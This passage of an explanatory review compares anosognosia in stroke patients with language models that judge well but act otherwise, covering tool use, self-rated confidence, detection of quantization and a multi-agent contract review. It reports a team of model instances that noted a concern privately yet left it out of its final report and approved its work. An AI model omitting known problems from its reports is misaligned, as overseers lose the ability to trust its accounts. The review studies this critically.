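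Eighteen models received each task under two prompts. The judging prompt lists the available tools and asks which are essential, but doesn't let the model do the task. The acting prompt gives the model the task and lets it choose whether to use the tools.

The score for each prompt is the number of tools that appear in both the model's selection and the correct set, divided by the number that appear in either. If a task needs two tools and the model selects one of them plus an unnecessary one, it scores 1/3. On a task that needs no tools, the model scores 1 if it selects none and 0 otherwise, so its average on these tasks is the share on which it selected none.

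The table gives percentages for the 398 tasks that need no tools.

| Model | Judging score | Acting score | Judged right, acted wrong | Judged wrong, acted right | Directional gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5 | 94 | 59 | 39 | 3 | +36 |
| gpt-5.5 | 68 | 33 | 45 | 10 | +35 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | 45 | 14 | 42 | 8 | +34 |
| gpt-4o | 24 | 46 | 10 | 32 | −22 |
| Qwen3 235B, thinking | 25 | 19 | 20 | 14 | +6 |
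| Qwen3 235B, instruct | 8 | 45 | 2 | 39 | −37 |

gpt-5 nearly always judged correctly that it needed no tool, but used one anyway on 41% of the tasks. The older gpt-4o had the opposite pattern, using a tool on only about half of the tasks even though it said it needed one on about three-quarters.

The directional gap is the percentage of tasks that a model judged correctly but acted on wrongly, minus the percentage with the opposite pattern. A positive gap means the model judges better than it acts. On tasks that need no tools, the gap equals the judging score minus the acting score, so it cannot show whether a model's actions follow its judgements on individual tasks.

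The published percentages allow a rough check of whether each model's actions followed its judgements. gpt-4o used no tool on 60% of the tasks where it judged that it needed none, and on 42% of those where it judged that it needed one. For gpt-5, the figures are 59% and 57%. gpt-4o's actions therefore followed its judgements somewhat, although those judgements were much less accurate than gpt-5's, while gpt-5's actions hardly followed its judgements at all. The comparison for gpt-5 is uncertain because it judged that it needed a tool on only 23 of these tasks.

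Li, Yue and colleagues also report that reasoning narrows the gap between judging and acting on tasks that do need tools. The gap was 42.6 points for the instruct version of Qwen3 235B, which answers without long reasoning, and 2.0 points for the thinking version. Both versions judged these tasks almost perfectly, so the difference came from their scores for acting, which were 57 for the instruct version and 97 for the thinking version.

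On tasks that need no tools, the acting score fell from 45 to 19 in the thinking version, because it used tools more often on those tasks too. It seems to have a lower threshold for using tools rather than better control over when to use them. This helps when tools are necessary and hurts when they are not. Changing the threshold can almost eliminate the gap between judgement and action without making actions depend more closely on judgements.

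### Whether the two prompts ask for the same knowledge

The question in the judging prompt is whether a tool is essential. A model may correctly answer no and still use the tool to check its work, as a person who can spell a word may look it up before printing it on a poster. The acting prompt contains only the task, with no warning that unnecessary tool use counts as a mistake. gpt-5's behaviour may therefore reflect a sensible preference for checking rather than a failure to act on its own judgement. Abstention tests have the same problem when they do not specify the penalty for a wrong answer.

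gpt-4o's pattern could come from the wording too. A list of tools may suggest that at least some of them are necessary, and the model may mark a relevant tool as essential when it could manage without it. If so, its behaviour is a better guide to what it can do than its answers are.

The correct answers are also the same for every model. Language models labelled a tool as external if it involved something that models in general cannot do reliably, such as getting live data, reaching private records or doing complex calculations. Human annotators agreed with about 90% of the labels they checked. A model can do well on the judging prompt by knowing what language models can usually do, without knowing anything about its own abilities.

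Some tools may have helped even on tasks that supposedly needed none. Six of the seven models that used tools least on these tasks, including gpt-5, completed only about 60% of them correctly, while ten of the other eleven completed at least 83% correctly. The tools may have improved the answers, or GPT-4.1, which graded them, may have preferred answers supported by a tool. If the tools did help, many of the actions the benchmark counts as wrong were good decisions.

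In a fairer comparison, researchers would ask the model, in the same conversation, whether it expects a tool to improve its answer, and would tell it the penalty for using one. They would then compare its success with and without the tool to see whether its judgement was right and whether its action made sense given that judgement.

### Letting a program act on the ratings

In KAware, the judgement and the action come from separate prompts, and nothing makes the model use one to guide the other. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* adds an external system that uses the model's judgement to guide its action. The study first asked nine models to rate their chance of success before solving each of 100 problems, and their confidence in the answer afterwards. Models generally did better on problems they had rated higher, but they did not consistently reason for longer when their ratings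 were low. When their ratings were high, Anthropic's models tended to reason for less time, while several open models reasoned for longer.

The study calls the second rating a "judgement of learning". Nelson and Narens use that term for a prediction about remembering something later, but here the model is rating an answer it has already given. Because this rating comes after the reasoning, it cannot have determined how long the reasoning was. Only the first rating could have done so, and for Anthropic's models it does seem to be related to length in a sensible direction. Reasoning for longer is also not always the right response to doubt, since Nelson and Leonesio's learners gained very little from spending extra time on difficult items.

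The study used the ratings in a "metacognitive harness" built around Claude Sonnet 4.6. A small classifier, fitted to the model's ratings on the 100 problems, predicts from the two ratings whether a new answer is right. If the prediction is not favourable enough, the program asks for another attempt, up to four in all. The model sees its earlier answers, ratings and reasons for doubt, but not its earlier reasoning. A separate judge then picks one of the answers without seeing the ratings.

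The harness raised accuracy from 48.3% to 56.9% on 1,859 problems in science, programming and visual reasoning. Making several attempts would produce part of that gain under any rule, so the study also tested an aggregator, which always makes four attempts and picks an answer without using self-ratings, and Self-Refine, in which the model criticises its answer and revises it if it may be wrong.

| Method | Correct (%) | At least one attempt correct (%) | Average attempts | Cost per problem |
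|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 48.3 | 48.3 | 1.0 | $0.29 |
| Self-Refine | 52.4 | 56.6 | 1.5 | $0.45 |
| Aggregator | 53.7 | 60.5 | 4.0 | $1.42 |
| Metacognitive harness | 56.9 | 62.2 | 2.4 | $0.78 |

The aggregator gained 5.4 points without any self-ratings, compared with the harness's 8.6. The ratings may explain some of the 3.2-point difference, but the harness also showed the model its earlier answers and doubts, which may have helped too. The harness beat the aggregator by 4.6 points on visual reasoning and 3.0 on science, but by only 0.9 on programming. Its clearer advantage is that it made fewer attempts and cost little more than half as much.

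A smaller experiment tested more directly whether the ratings are useful for deciding when to retry. On 100 problems, a single attempt got 44% right, the harness got 47%, and a version that retried at random, with the same average number of attempts, got 45.7%. The 95% confidence interval for the harness ran from 37% to 57%, so this experiment cannot show that retrying in response to doubt works better than retrying at random.

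In the main results, retrying helped on problems where the model had little confidence in its first answer. The harness raised accuracy on these from 16% to 42%. Where the model's confidence was high, accuracy fell slightly, from 67% to 64%. The low-confidence problems left more room for improvement, but the model had at least identified, through its ratings, the problems it was likely to get wrong in a single attempt.

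The ratings were much less useful for choosing among several answers to the same problem. They varied over five times as much between problems as between attempts at one problem. In the smaller experiment, picking the highest-rated answer was right 44% of the time, no better than a single attempt. The ratings seem to track how hard a problem is for the model better than whether a particular attempt succeeded.

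The model can also act on its doubts to some extent without the harness. Self-Refine has the model critique and revise its own answer, with no classifier to trigger the revision, and this produced a gain nearly half as large as the harness's.

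## Models asked about an impairment imposed on them

Researchers can impair a copy of an open language model and ask it and the intact original the same questions, a comparison that is impossible with a stroke patient.

A convenient impairment is quantization, which stores a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) at lower precision. Many open models use 16 bits for each weight. Eight bits allow only 256 different values and four bits allow only 16, so each weight must be rounded to an available value. Usually a small group of weights, perhaps 128, shares a scale that sets the spacing between those values. People quantize models to save memory and generally accept a small loss of accuracy.

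### Asking a model about its own precision

Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026), in *Anosognosia in LLMs*, tested whether four open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could detect that they had been quantized. They compared each 16-bit original with 8-bit and 4-bit versions made by several methods. They asked the models whether they had any internal modification, whether their weights were quantized, and whether those weights had 16, 8 or 4 bits. Each question had 240 variants, and the models had to answer without reasoning first.

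The 8-bit versions answered much like the originals. At 4 bits, Qwen3-8B said more often that it was quantized, but Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-32B hardly changed, and results varied widely between quantization methods. Izawa and colleagues attribute the changes at 4 bits to general damage rather than to the models recognizing that they were quantized. A model that seldom said "quantized" before will say it more often once it starts to answer erratically.

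This is weaker evidence of anosognosia than the title suggests, because most of the 8-bit versions had no deficit to notice. On MMLU-Pro, a hard test of academic knowledge, three of the four models scored on average within 0.2 points of their originals at 8 bits. If one of these versions denied any modification, the denial was wrong about its weights, but a claim that it could do as much as before would have been correct. Patients with anosognosia are wrong about what they can do, and none of the three questions was about the models' abilities.

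Other versions did have a severe deficit. Quantizing Qwen3-32B to 4 bits by rounding each weight to the nearest available value, the simplest method, cut its score from 69.1% to 25.8% on one benchmark but by only 3.9 points on another. A version like this would be a better subject. Researchers could ask it to predict its score on each benchmark and check whether it predicted a low score on the right one.

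### Watching a video and reading an answer

Izawa and colleagues also put a model's own answer to an ordinary question into the conversation before asking about its precision. They took the idea from stroke rehabilitation. *Restoring awareness* (Besharati, Crucianelli and Fotopoulou, 2014) describes LM, a 76-year-old woman who denied that her left side was paralysed and said that she could walk and clap. After watching a 90-second recording of herself answering questions about her paralysis, she immediately said that she had not been very realistic, and she was still aware of the paralysis a month later.

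Patients typically still deny the paralysis when someone moves the arm into view, so the recording must have helped LM by doing more than showing her the arm. She may have judged herself better from the outside, as she would another person. Not trying to move while she watched may also have helped.

The evidence for video treatment is promising but limited. *Systematic Review of the Treatment of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia in Stroke* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2025) found nine small treatment studies and no randomised trials. Three of the studies used video, with four patients in total. All four improved, but one relapsed. Anosognosia often fades without treatment, though gradual recovery is a poor explanation for a change as sudden as LM's.

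Reading their own answers did not consistently help the models. But the comparison with the patient LM is unequal, because her paralysis was obvious in the recording, whereas a quantized model's answer contains hardly any trace of its precision. Izawa and colleagues had each 16-bit original read answers from all three versions, and trained a probe on its activations to identify which version had written each answer. The probe was right just under 40% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. A closer comparison would be showing a patient a recording of herself drinking from a cup with her good hand, which would give her no evidence about her other hand.

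The models did better when they could compare answers. After training, the 16-bit originals picked out the 4-bit answer from a set of three more than 85% of the time. When they saw one answer at a time, they named the right precision only 35% to 39% of the time. A quantized model reading one of its own answers has nothing to compare it with, whereas the patient LM knew what a working arm looks like.

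### Whether a model has any way to tell

Quantization leaves a clear trace in the activations but little trace in the answers. When all three versions read the same prompt, a probe could identify the version with nearly 100% accuracy just after the first quantized layer and through the middle layers. Its accuracy fell in the final third of the layers but stayed above 80%. The probe may not have detected low precision as such, because each version has its own fixed weights and processes a prompt slightly differently, and a probe can learn to tell the versions apart by any consistent difference.

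Izawa and colleagues next tried to train the models to report the difference. They added a small set of weights, identical for all three versions, and trained them to answer with the right number of bits. Accuracy passed 90% within about 600 steps and later reached 100%. As a control, they repeated the training with three identical 16-bit copies labelled as if they differed. Accuracy stayed at chance, so the earlier success must have relied on a real difference inside the models.

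The skill did not transfer to other kinds of quantization. The trained models reported 16 bits when an unfamiliar method had reduced their weights to 8 bits, and accuracy fell sharply even when only the size of the weight groups changed. They had apparently learned to recognise particular versions. Training also made the 16-bit originals more likely to report that they were abnormal.

Models can report some other disturbances without special training. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) disturbed the activations of eight models while the models read one sentence, either by setting random entries to zero (dropout) or by adding random noise. When the disturbance was strong enough, every model could identify which of two sentences was affected with at least about 80% accuracy, and most were always right.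 In a test with a single sentence, most models reported dropout at least 66% of the time and noise at least 95.9% of the time at the highest strengths. When there was no disturbance, no model reported one more than 12.6% of the time.

So a model's answers can draw on its activations in some way. Quantization is probably harder to detect this way because it affects every token in every conversation, including the question about precision, whereas the noise experiment left the rest of the prompt undisturbed, so it could serve as a comparison. A quantized model would need some stored record of its normal state, and Izawa and colleagues suggest training models to memorise one. Fornasiere and colleagues have not yet tested quantization.

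Low confidence is another possible clue that a model has been quantized. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) reports that 4-bit models tend to be slightly less confident than their originals. But low confidence on any one question would not show whether the cause was quantization or the difficulty of the question.

A fair experiment on quantization needs other controls besides a comparison with the 16-bit model. Fornasiere and colleagues asked unrelated questions, such as whether the sentence was in French, to check that the disturbance did not simply make models say yes. Researchers should also test a harmless change to the weights that is about as large as the one quantization makes. If a model reports that change just as often, it is detecting that its weights changed, not that it is impaired.

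A model can also deny an impairment because it has a high threshold for saying yes. Olmo 3.1 32B was good at locating the disturbed sentence but rarely reported a disturbance. Fornasiere and colleagues traced this to a training stage that made the model less likely to say yes when uncertain, but no worse at detecting disturbances.

### Looking for compensation

A model might work around an impairment it cannot report, as some patients do when they grip a tray near the middle. Izawa and colleagues did not test for this. A suitable test would not mention quantization.

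Researchers could give the original model and a badly impaired 4-bit version the same maths problems, with a calculator available and a stated penalty for using it. They would first test both models on each problem several times without the calculator, to find the problems that only the original can reliably solve. If the 4-bit version compensates for its impairment, it should use the calculator more than the original does, mainly on those problems.

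Suppose the original model uses the calculator on 20% of the problems that both versions can solve and on 30% of those that only the original can solve. If the figures for the 4-bit version are 22% and 60%, its calculator use has risen mainly on the problems it can no longer solve. If they are 50% and 60%, it has become more cautious on both kinds of problem. Quantization may also damage the ability to use a calculator, so the researchers would have to check that the 4-bit version can still use one when told to.

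A model could pass this test without knowing that anything had happened to it. Cacioli (2026), in *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, gave Llama 3 8B the same 3,000 trivia questions at 16 bits and at roughly 5 bits. In four subject areas, the AUROC of its token probabilities ranged from 0.64 to 0.68 at 16 bits and from 0.62 to 0.71 at roughly 5 bits, so its confidence was about as informative after quantization as before. A model that uses the calculator whenever its confidence is low would use it more as it got worse.

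Such a test should measure a model's confidence by its token probabilities, not by the confidence it states. Kumaran and colleagues found that stated confidence differed from the actual success rate by an average of 16 to 27 points, depending on the model, compared with 3 to 11 points for adjusted token probabilities.

### Contradictions that a team did not report

In *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint*, Fukui (2026) impaired how models worked together without changing their weights. The study used four long documents, each with four contradictions between distant sections. For example, one clause in a contract sends all disputes to arbitration, while another sends disputes about termination to a court in Tokyo.

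Either one instance of a model reviewed the whole document, or five instances each reviewed some of the sections and the system combined their work into one report. Another model then checked the report against a list of the contradictions. Each detection rate comes from about 160 checks, and each false-alarm rate comes from 96 checks on documents without contradictions.

| Model | Found by one reader (%) | Found by team (%) | Team's false alarms (%) |
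|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.4 | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.2 | 5.6 | 4.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, no reasoning | 77.5 | 13.8 | 6.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, reasoning | 76.9 | 26.2 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5 | 71.9 | 1.2 | 3.1 |
| Grok-4 | 78.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.4 | 1.9 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 61.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

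Most of this drop is unsurprising, since a reader cannot compare two clauses after seeing only one. The workers' instructions also gave section names that did not match the documents. Fukui corrected the names and repeated the test on two documents, using Opus 4.7 without reasoning. A single reader found 87.5% of the contradictions and the team found 15%, so the wrong names do not explain the drop.

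Fukui makes a more unusual claim about a few runs in which the team seemed to recognise problems that its report left out. The instances kept private notes, separate from their work. In one review of the contract by Opus 4.7 with reasoning, an instance wrote in its notes that the agreement was "mutual on the surface and ran one direction underneath", and listed several clauses that favoured the same party. The final report flagged none of the four contradictions and approved the team's work. Fukui calls this anosodiaphoria, indifference to a known deficit.

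The note is poor evidence that the instance had seen the contradictions. It describes an unfair contract, but an unfair contract can be consistent. The quoted notes don't mention that two clauses send the same dispute to different places.

A patient with anosodiaphoria is unconcerned about her own paralysis. The nearest equivalent here would be an instance that notes it has read only two sections of the contract and then vouches for the whole document. Ignoring the contradictions would not be equivalent, even if the instance had seen them, because they were flaws in the contract and not in the model.

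Fukui reports something a little closer to this. In 38 runs, workers remarked that their instructions did not match the document, and these runs were about as likely to miss everything as the 82 in which no worker remarked on it. Noticing this problem with their own situation did not help, but correcting the instructions made little difference either, so the workers may not have been able to do anything useful about it.

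The workflow may also have lost the information, since a private note helps the final report only if its content reaches whoever writes the report. Fukui describes the workers as independent and unaware of one another, yet in this run they discuss an absent colleague and one compares clauses from at least five sections, so it is hard to tell what information reached which worker. The checking model also saw only the first 8,000 characters of each report, so it could have missed a warning near the end.

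It is also unclear how common such runs are. Fukui tried to count them using a model as judge, but only 17% to 50% of the runs it flagged were genuine, depending on the prompt. Searching for reassuring phrases also failed, because "resolved" and "locked" often referred to something harmless. Fukui therefore gives no rate, and also accepts that the data cannot establish why the concern went elsewhere.

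### What the clinical terms add

Fukui borrows a second medical term, "iatrogenic", for harm that a treatment causes. Later Claude models missed fewer contradictions when working in teams but raised more false alarms, and Fukui attributes both changes to stronger alignment training. A lower threshold for reporting a problem would produce both changes. But successive models differ in much besides alignment training, so the study did not isolate the cause that "iatrogenic" implies.

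*M-CARE* (2026) proposes standard clinical case reports for models, with an atlas of 20 cases. One of them, "Context Anosognosia", describes an agent that was unaware its context had degraded. A common format could make such cases easier to compare. But in another case, the diagnosis depended on the level at which the behaviour was measured, which is a reason to describe the measurement before naming a disorder.

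*Whose Psychiatry Was Summoned?* (2026) responds to a psychodynamic assessment of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. It argues that clinical interpretation is reliable only because clinicians check what patients say against other evidence, and that this assessment lacked such checks. The article nevertheless compares the model's inconsistent preferences to anosognosia, because in both cases self-description does not match behaviour.

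Models are also trained on a great deal of text about mental illness. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) points out that this includes clinical textbooks, questionnaires and patients' own accounts. A model can therefore sound like a patient without sharing whatever process produces the symptom in people. Some researchers have proposed trying psychological treatments on models before testing them on people. If the model only sounds like a patient, the results could misdirect the human trial.

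Borrowed terms can also lose the distinctions that made them useful. *Confabulation* (2024) explains that some writers prefer "confabulation" to "hallucination" for a model's false statements because "hallucination" implies that the model perceives something. Yet researchers often use the two words interchangeably.

The clinical comparison helped in the quantization study because it suggested showing models their own answers. But "anosognosia" is a misleading description, because patients have lost an awareness of their bodies that they once had, whereas even the unquantized models could not reliably state their own precision. "Anosodiaphoria" fits the contract review even less well. "Noted something and did not report it" is less striking, but it does not imply that the model had a deficit or was indifferent to one.

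## What the cases have in common and what a dissociation can prove

In most of the cases so far, a person or model seems to know about a problem but behaves as if it did not exist. The cases are only loosely comparable, because researchers measured the knowledge in very different ways and did not always look for the opposite pattern.

| Case | Knowledge | How researchers measured it | Expected action | What happened | Reverse pattern |
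|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke patients who admit their paralysis | One arm does not work | Interview questions | Use one hand | 15 of 52 failed on the actions | Yes: 17 of the 48 who did not admit it adjusted |
| Goal neglect | A plus or minus sign says which side to watch | Asking people to state the rule | Watch that side | 15 of 90 healthy adults ignored the sign | Not tested |
| Frontal patients in the gambling task | Which decks lose money | Broad questions during the game | Avoid those decks | Several patients kept choosing them | Disputed: healthy players may choose well before they can say why |
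| Adults with OCD in the bucket game | How settled the particles are | Confidence ratings | Move little after a near miss | They moved too far | Yes, in compulsive people online, who moved normally but were overconfident |
| Models that keep nearly every answer | Unclear | No separate measure | Withdraw doubtful answers | Five models kept at least 95% | Unclear |
| Reasoning models on incomplete maths problems | Information is missing | Their written reasoning | Say so and stop | They stopped in about 40% of the cases where they had noticed | Partly: other models reacted to inserted doubt but did not report their own errors |
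| Gemma 2 in the bandit game | The best button | Its written calculation | Press that button | It did so about 24% of the time | Yes: models trained only on moves followed the rule without stating it |
| gpt-5 choosing tools | The task needs no tool | A separate prompt | Use none | It used one on 41% of the tasks | Yes: gpt-4o acted better than it judged |

Quantized models are not in the table because Izawa and colleagues tested what the models could report, not whether they compensated.

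Only some of this knowledge is self-knowledge. Researchers found both patterns with the same pair of measures only for paralysis, the bucket game and tool use.

A correct report also does not show what information it was based on. Schmidt and Biafora (2023), in *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm*, describe someone who has to say whether a briefly flashed shape was a square or a diamond. She may learn that a certain spot on the screen flickers when the shape is a square, and answer correctly without seeing a shape.

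### Four reasons for not acting

A patient or language model that seems to know about a deficit may have learned to talk about it without having any signal of it. A patient who hears about her paralysis from the staff every day can repeat what they say, and a model can express doubt because people often do so in the text it learned from.

A real signal may also fail to reach the decision. A patient may know about the deficit in her arm when someone asks, then lose track of it when she reaches for a tray. Or the signal may reach the decision but be outweighed by habit or training, which is the most likely explanation for the man who agreed that he should not cut the string and kept cutting. Finally, not acting on the signal may be reasonable given the payoffs, as when a model with 30% confidence answers a question on a test with no penalty for errors.

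These explanations can be true together. The next table gives a judgement of how well each one survives the evidence.

| Case | Learned talk | Signal cut off | Signal outweighed | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted paralysis | Open | Open | Open | Unlikely |
| Goal neglect | No | Open | Open | No |
| Gambling task | Unlikely | Open | Open | Unlikely |
| OCD, bucket game | Unlikely | Open | Open | Unlikely |
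| Models that keep nearly every answer | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Incomplete maths problems | Unlikely | Unlikely | Open | Open |
| Bandit game | Unlikely | Unlikely | Open | No |
| gpt-5 choosing tools | Open | Open | Open | Open |

Goal neglect provides the most informative evidence about people. People who neglect the sign are able to follow the rule, and they gain nothing by ignoring it, which rules out both inability and incentive as explanations. It remains unclear whether they failed to think of the rule or whether other goals overrode it.

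When models remarked in writing that information was missing, the remark was still in the text from which they produced their answer, so it is hard to see how it could have been cut off from that process. Training to always give an answer may have outweighed the remark, or the models may have interpreted the task as requiring one. The second possibility is much less plausible for the models that Liu and colleagues tested, because the prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if a problem was unsolvable.

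The bandit game's instructions were to act on the calculation, so the payoffs don't explain the failures to do so. Most of these failures involved untried buttons, which suggests a habit of sticking to familiar ones.

All four explanations remain open for gpt-5 and for the models that kept nearly every answer, because the tests don't establish what the models knew or what they stood to gain or lose. Even a decision to keep or withdraw an answer may be learned talk. Cacioli contrasts DeepSeek-R1, which bet on many of the answers it withdrew, with Claude Haiku 4.5, whose bets and withdrawals supposedly always agreed. But the published counts cannot show whether Haiku bets on answers it withdraws, because it kept and bet on all 355 answers they include, although it withdrew 106 answers in the battery.

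### The argument for separate mechanisms

When one patient knows without acting and another acts without knowing, the two abilities may seem to depend on separate mechanisms. Neuropsychologists have made this argument about memory. A patient known as HM could still repeat six digits after surgeons removed parts of both his temporal lobes, but he could not form lasting memories of new events. Another patient, KF, could repeat only the first of two digits after a head injury, yet he learned pairs of words normally.

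At the time, the leading theory was that memories reach long-term storage through short-term memory. When Elizabeth Warrington described KF to Tim Shallice, he told her such a patient was theoretically impossible.

Shallice later examined this kind of reasoning in his 1988 book, *From Neuropsychology to Mental Structure*. Davies, in *Double Dissociation*, sets out the assumptions behind it. Applied to reporting a deficit and acting on it, the argument goes like this:

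1. The mind has parts that work fairly independently of one another.
2. Brain damage can weaken or remove parts but cannot add new ones, and the undamaged parts go on working as before.
3. All healthy people have the same parts, so two patients are like two copies of one system with different damage.
4. One patient reports her deficit normally but does not act on it. This could just mean that acting is harder, so that any damage affects it first.
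5. Another patient acts on her deficit normally but cannot report it, which should not happen if acting is simply harder.
6. The best explanation is that each ability needs some part that the other can do without.

Davies stresses that this is an inference to the best explanation, not a proof. A double dissociation only makes some explanations more plausible relative to others, and another explanation may still turn out to be better.

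The conclusion is also weaker than it sounds, because two abilities can each depend on a part the other doesn't use and share everything else. Chater's *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* compares a person who is allergic to prawns but can eat peanuts with one who is allergic to peanuts but can eat prawns. The two people form a double dissociation, but people do not have separate digestive systems for prawns and peanuts.

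Chater's other example involves no parts specialized for a single task. Someone with an injured right hand can pick fruit with her left but cannot write on a blackboard, while someone with injured legs can write on the blackboard from a chair but cannot pick fruit. Healthy people use the same hand and legs for both tasks, which differ only in which injury people can work around.

This matters for anosognosia because patients can learn workarounds for both kinds of test. One patient may practise a one-handed grip, and another may learn what answers the staff expect. The two could then appear to show a double dissociation even if their brain damage were identical.

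### One process that looks like two

Step 5 can also fail, even without workarounds. In *Quantifying Dissociations in Neuropsychological Research*, Bates, Appelbaum and colleagues (2003) imagine two patients, one who has lost 25% of a single resource, such as attention, and one who has lost 70% of it.

In the example, suppose a patient's score for reporting her deficit equals the percentage of the resource she has left. Her score for acting on it stays at 100 until she has lost 30% of the resource, then falls two points for each further percentage point she loses.

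| Patient | Resource left (%) | Reporting score | Acting score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly affected | 75 | 75 | 100 |
| Severely affected | 30 | 30 | 20 |

The mildly affected patient acts better than she reports, and the severely affected patient does the reverse. The two differ only in how much of one resource they have lost, even though their deficits seem opposite.

The sign of this is that the mildly affected patient scores higher on both tests. Davies explains that Shallice therefore requires a crossover between patients, in which each scores higher than the other on one test. If having more of a single resource never lowers a score, the patient with more of it will do at least as well on both tests, so that resource alone cannot produce a crossover.

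The tool-use results show why the requirement matters. gpt-5 scored higher for judging (94) than for acting (59), and gpt-4o scored lower for judging (24) than for acting (46). But gpt-5 beat gpt-4o on both, so the two models may differ only in one general ability. gpt-5.5 is a better comparison with gpt-4o because it judged better, scoring 68, and acted worse, scoring 33.

Even a crossover does not prove that two processes are separate if a change in one factor can raise one score and lower another. Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, argued that a single process can mimic a double dissociation. The results for Qwen3 235B illustrate this. Its thinking version acted better than its instruct version on tasks that needed tools and worse on tasks that did not. This is a clear crossover, but a lower threshold for using tools would explain both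 differences.

Dunn and Kirsner proposed looking instead for a "reversed association", in which the two scores rise together in some conditions and move in opposite directions in others. For Qwen3, a change in threshold alone could not produce both patterns, because it always moves the two scores in opposite directions.

Yet this stronger pattern also proves less than Dunn and Kirsner thought. In *Beyond Existence*, Kadlec and van Rooij agree that a reversed association requires at least two processes if each score only rises or only falls as a process gets stronger. But they show that one process may depend entirely on the other. Suppose that one test measures *p* and another measures *p* + *q*, where *q* is always −*p*². As *p* grows from zero, both scores rise until *p* reaches 0.5. After that, the first keeps rising and the second falls, although *p* determines both scores.

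*Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts* (Schmidt, Wolkersdorfer and colleagues, 2026) defends double dissociations. It compares a measure of awareness to a barometer. For a double dissociation, the barometer may sometimes stick, as long as it does not systematically move the wrong way. A single dissociation in which awareness seems absent requires a barometer that registers every change, however small. By that standard, the interview may be too coarse to detect some explicit awareness in a patient who denies her paralysis but shifts her grip.

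Schmidt and colleagues' condition is reasonable for the measures they study, such as how well people can see a briefly flashed shape. Tool use does not meet it, because a lower threshold improves one score and worsens the other. Abstention does not meet it either, because greater caution improves scores on unanswerable questions and worsens them on answerable ones.

### Unreliable tests and striking cases

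Random error can also produce opposite patterns. Of the 100 stroke patients who answered questions and attempted actions, 17 failed only on the questions and 15 failed only on the actions.

The counts alone cannot establish two kinds of awareness, because random error in two tests of a single kind could produce them. Suppose both tests measured the same awareness with a reliability of 0.54 each, scores followed a bell curve, and each cut-off divided the patients in half. The tests would then disagree about 32 of the 100 patients, about 16 in each direction, which is almost exactly what happened. The calculation does not show that the tests were that unreliable, and random error would be unlikely to make the questions and the actions form separate components, as they did.

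A statistical safeguard is to require that a person score abnormally low on one test, and that the gap between her scores on the two tests be larger than healthy people's gaps. *On the Relation between Face and Object Recognition in Developmental Prosopagnosia* applies this standard to people who have trouble recognising faces.

A gap of a given size between a patient's scores on two tests is more unusual when the tests are closely correlated. In Bates and colleagues' samples of neurological patients, the correlation ranged from 0.21 to 0.84, depending on the pair of tests. If scores follow a bell curve, about 43% of patients would have a gap of at least one standard deviation at the lowest correlation, but only about 8% at the highest.

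Researchers can also mislead themselves by choosing striking cases. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes a neural network with a single mechanism that produced apparent double dissociations at the two ends of a bell curve of results. Anyone who saw only those extremes might conclude that the network had two mechanisms. A researcher who already believes in two mechanisms can make the problem worse by dismissing patients with both deficits as impure cases.

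Bullinaria and Chater (1996) reply in *Double dissociation, modularity, and distributed organization* that double dissociations in neural networks typically disappear as the networks get larger. Bullinaria explains in *Connectionist Neuropsychology* that a single artificial neuron can act as a module in a very small network. Damage to larger networks tends to destroy irregular items, such as words with unusual pronunciations, before regular ones. The opposite can happen if the irregular items are much more common, so researchers have to match items for frequency.

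Selecting trials is as risky as selecting patients. Schmidt and colleagues criticise experimenters who select the trials where people said they saw nothing and treat whatever happened on them as unconscious. Such ratings are low partly by chance. Similarly, if an investigator collects only the questions that a model answered despite reporting very low confidence, some of those reports will be lower than the model usually gives for the same question, so the gap between its doubt and its behaviour will look larger than it is.

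Several dissociations that fit together are more persuasive than one striking pair. Bottini, Magnani and colleagues (2018), in *Multiple Dissociations in Patients With Disorders of Body Awareness*, point out that neglect and denial of paralysis doubly dissociate, and that patients may be aware of lost sensation but not of paralysis. They also describe a patient who became aware of his paralysis while researchers passed a weak electric current over his right premotor cortex, but only when he tried to move with his eyes open. He still denied the paralysis when he judged movements he had not attempted.

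Bottini and colleagues think awareness may depend on several distinct systems. They also acknowledge a rival theory, in which all these disorders arise from how the brain combines its predictions with sensory evidence.

### What carries over to language models

Two of the argument's assumptions fit language models badly. A stroke patient had an intact brain before her stroke, so the damage presumably broke an existing link between knowing and acting. A model that judges well and acts badly may never have had that link. Quantized models are an exception, since researchers can compare them with the original models.

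gpt-4o and gpt-5.5 had different training, so they are not comparable to two damaged copies of one system. Their opposite patterns may reflect that difference in training, so comparing them cannot show that judging and acting are separate within either model.

Averaging results across models raises a similar difficulty. The neuropsychologist Alfonso Caramazza argued that researchers can justify averaging patients' scores only if the patients have the same damage in every relevant respect. Models from six companies are unlikely to meet that standard.

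Correlations across models can also arise partly because one measure is used to calculate the other. Cacioli tried to predict the withdraw deltas of 20 models. Accuracy alone explained 3% of the variation, and adding the share of errors that each model kept raised this to 36%. But the formula for the delta includes that share. When Cacioli replaced the delta with the correlation between keeping an answer and being right, adding the share of errors kept raised the variation explained by only 17 percentage points instead of 33, and the result was not statistically significant.

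Models' reports are harder to interpret than patients' because patients learned to talk about doubt and weakness partly by feeling them and, as far as anyone knows, models did not. A model's fluent description of its own uncertainty is therefore weak evidence of that uncertainty unless such descriptions are right more often than chance.

Prompts can also change the behaviour researchers are trying to measure. The reasoning models abstained far more often when told to check for missing information, much as reminders help some patients. But there is no obvious reason to treat the model's behaviour without that instruction as natural and the instruction as an aid.

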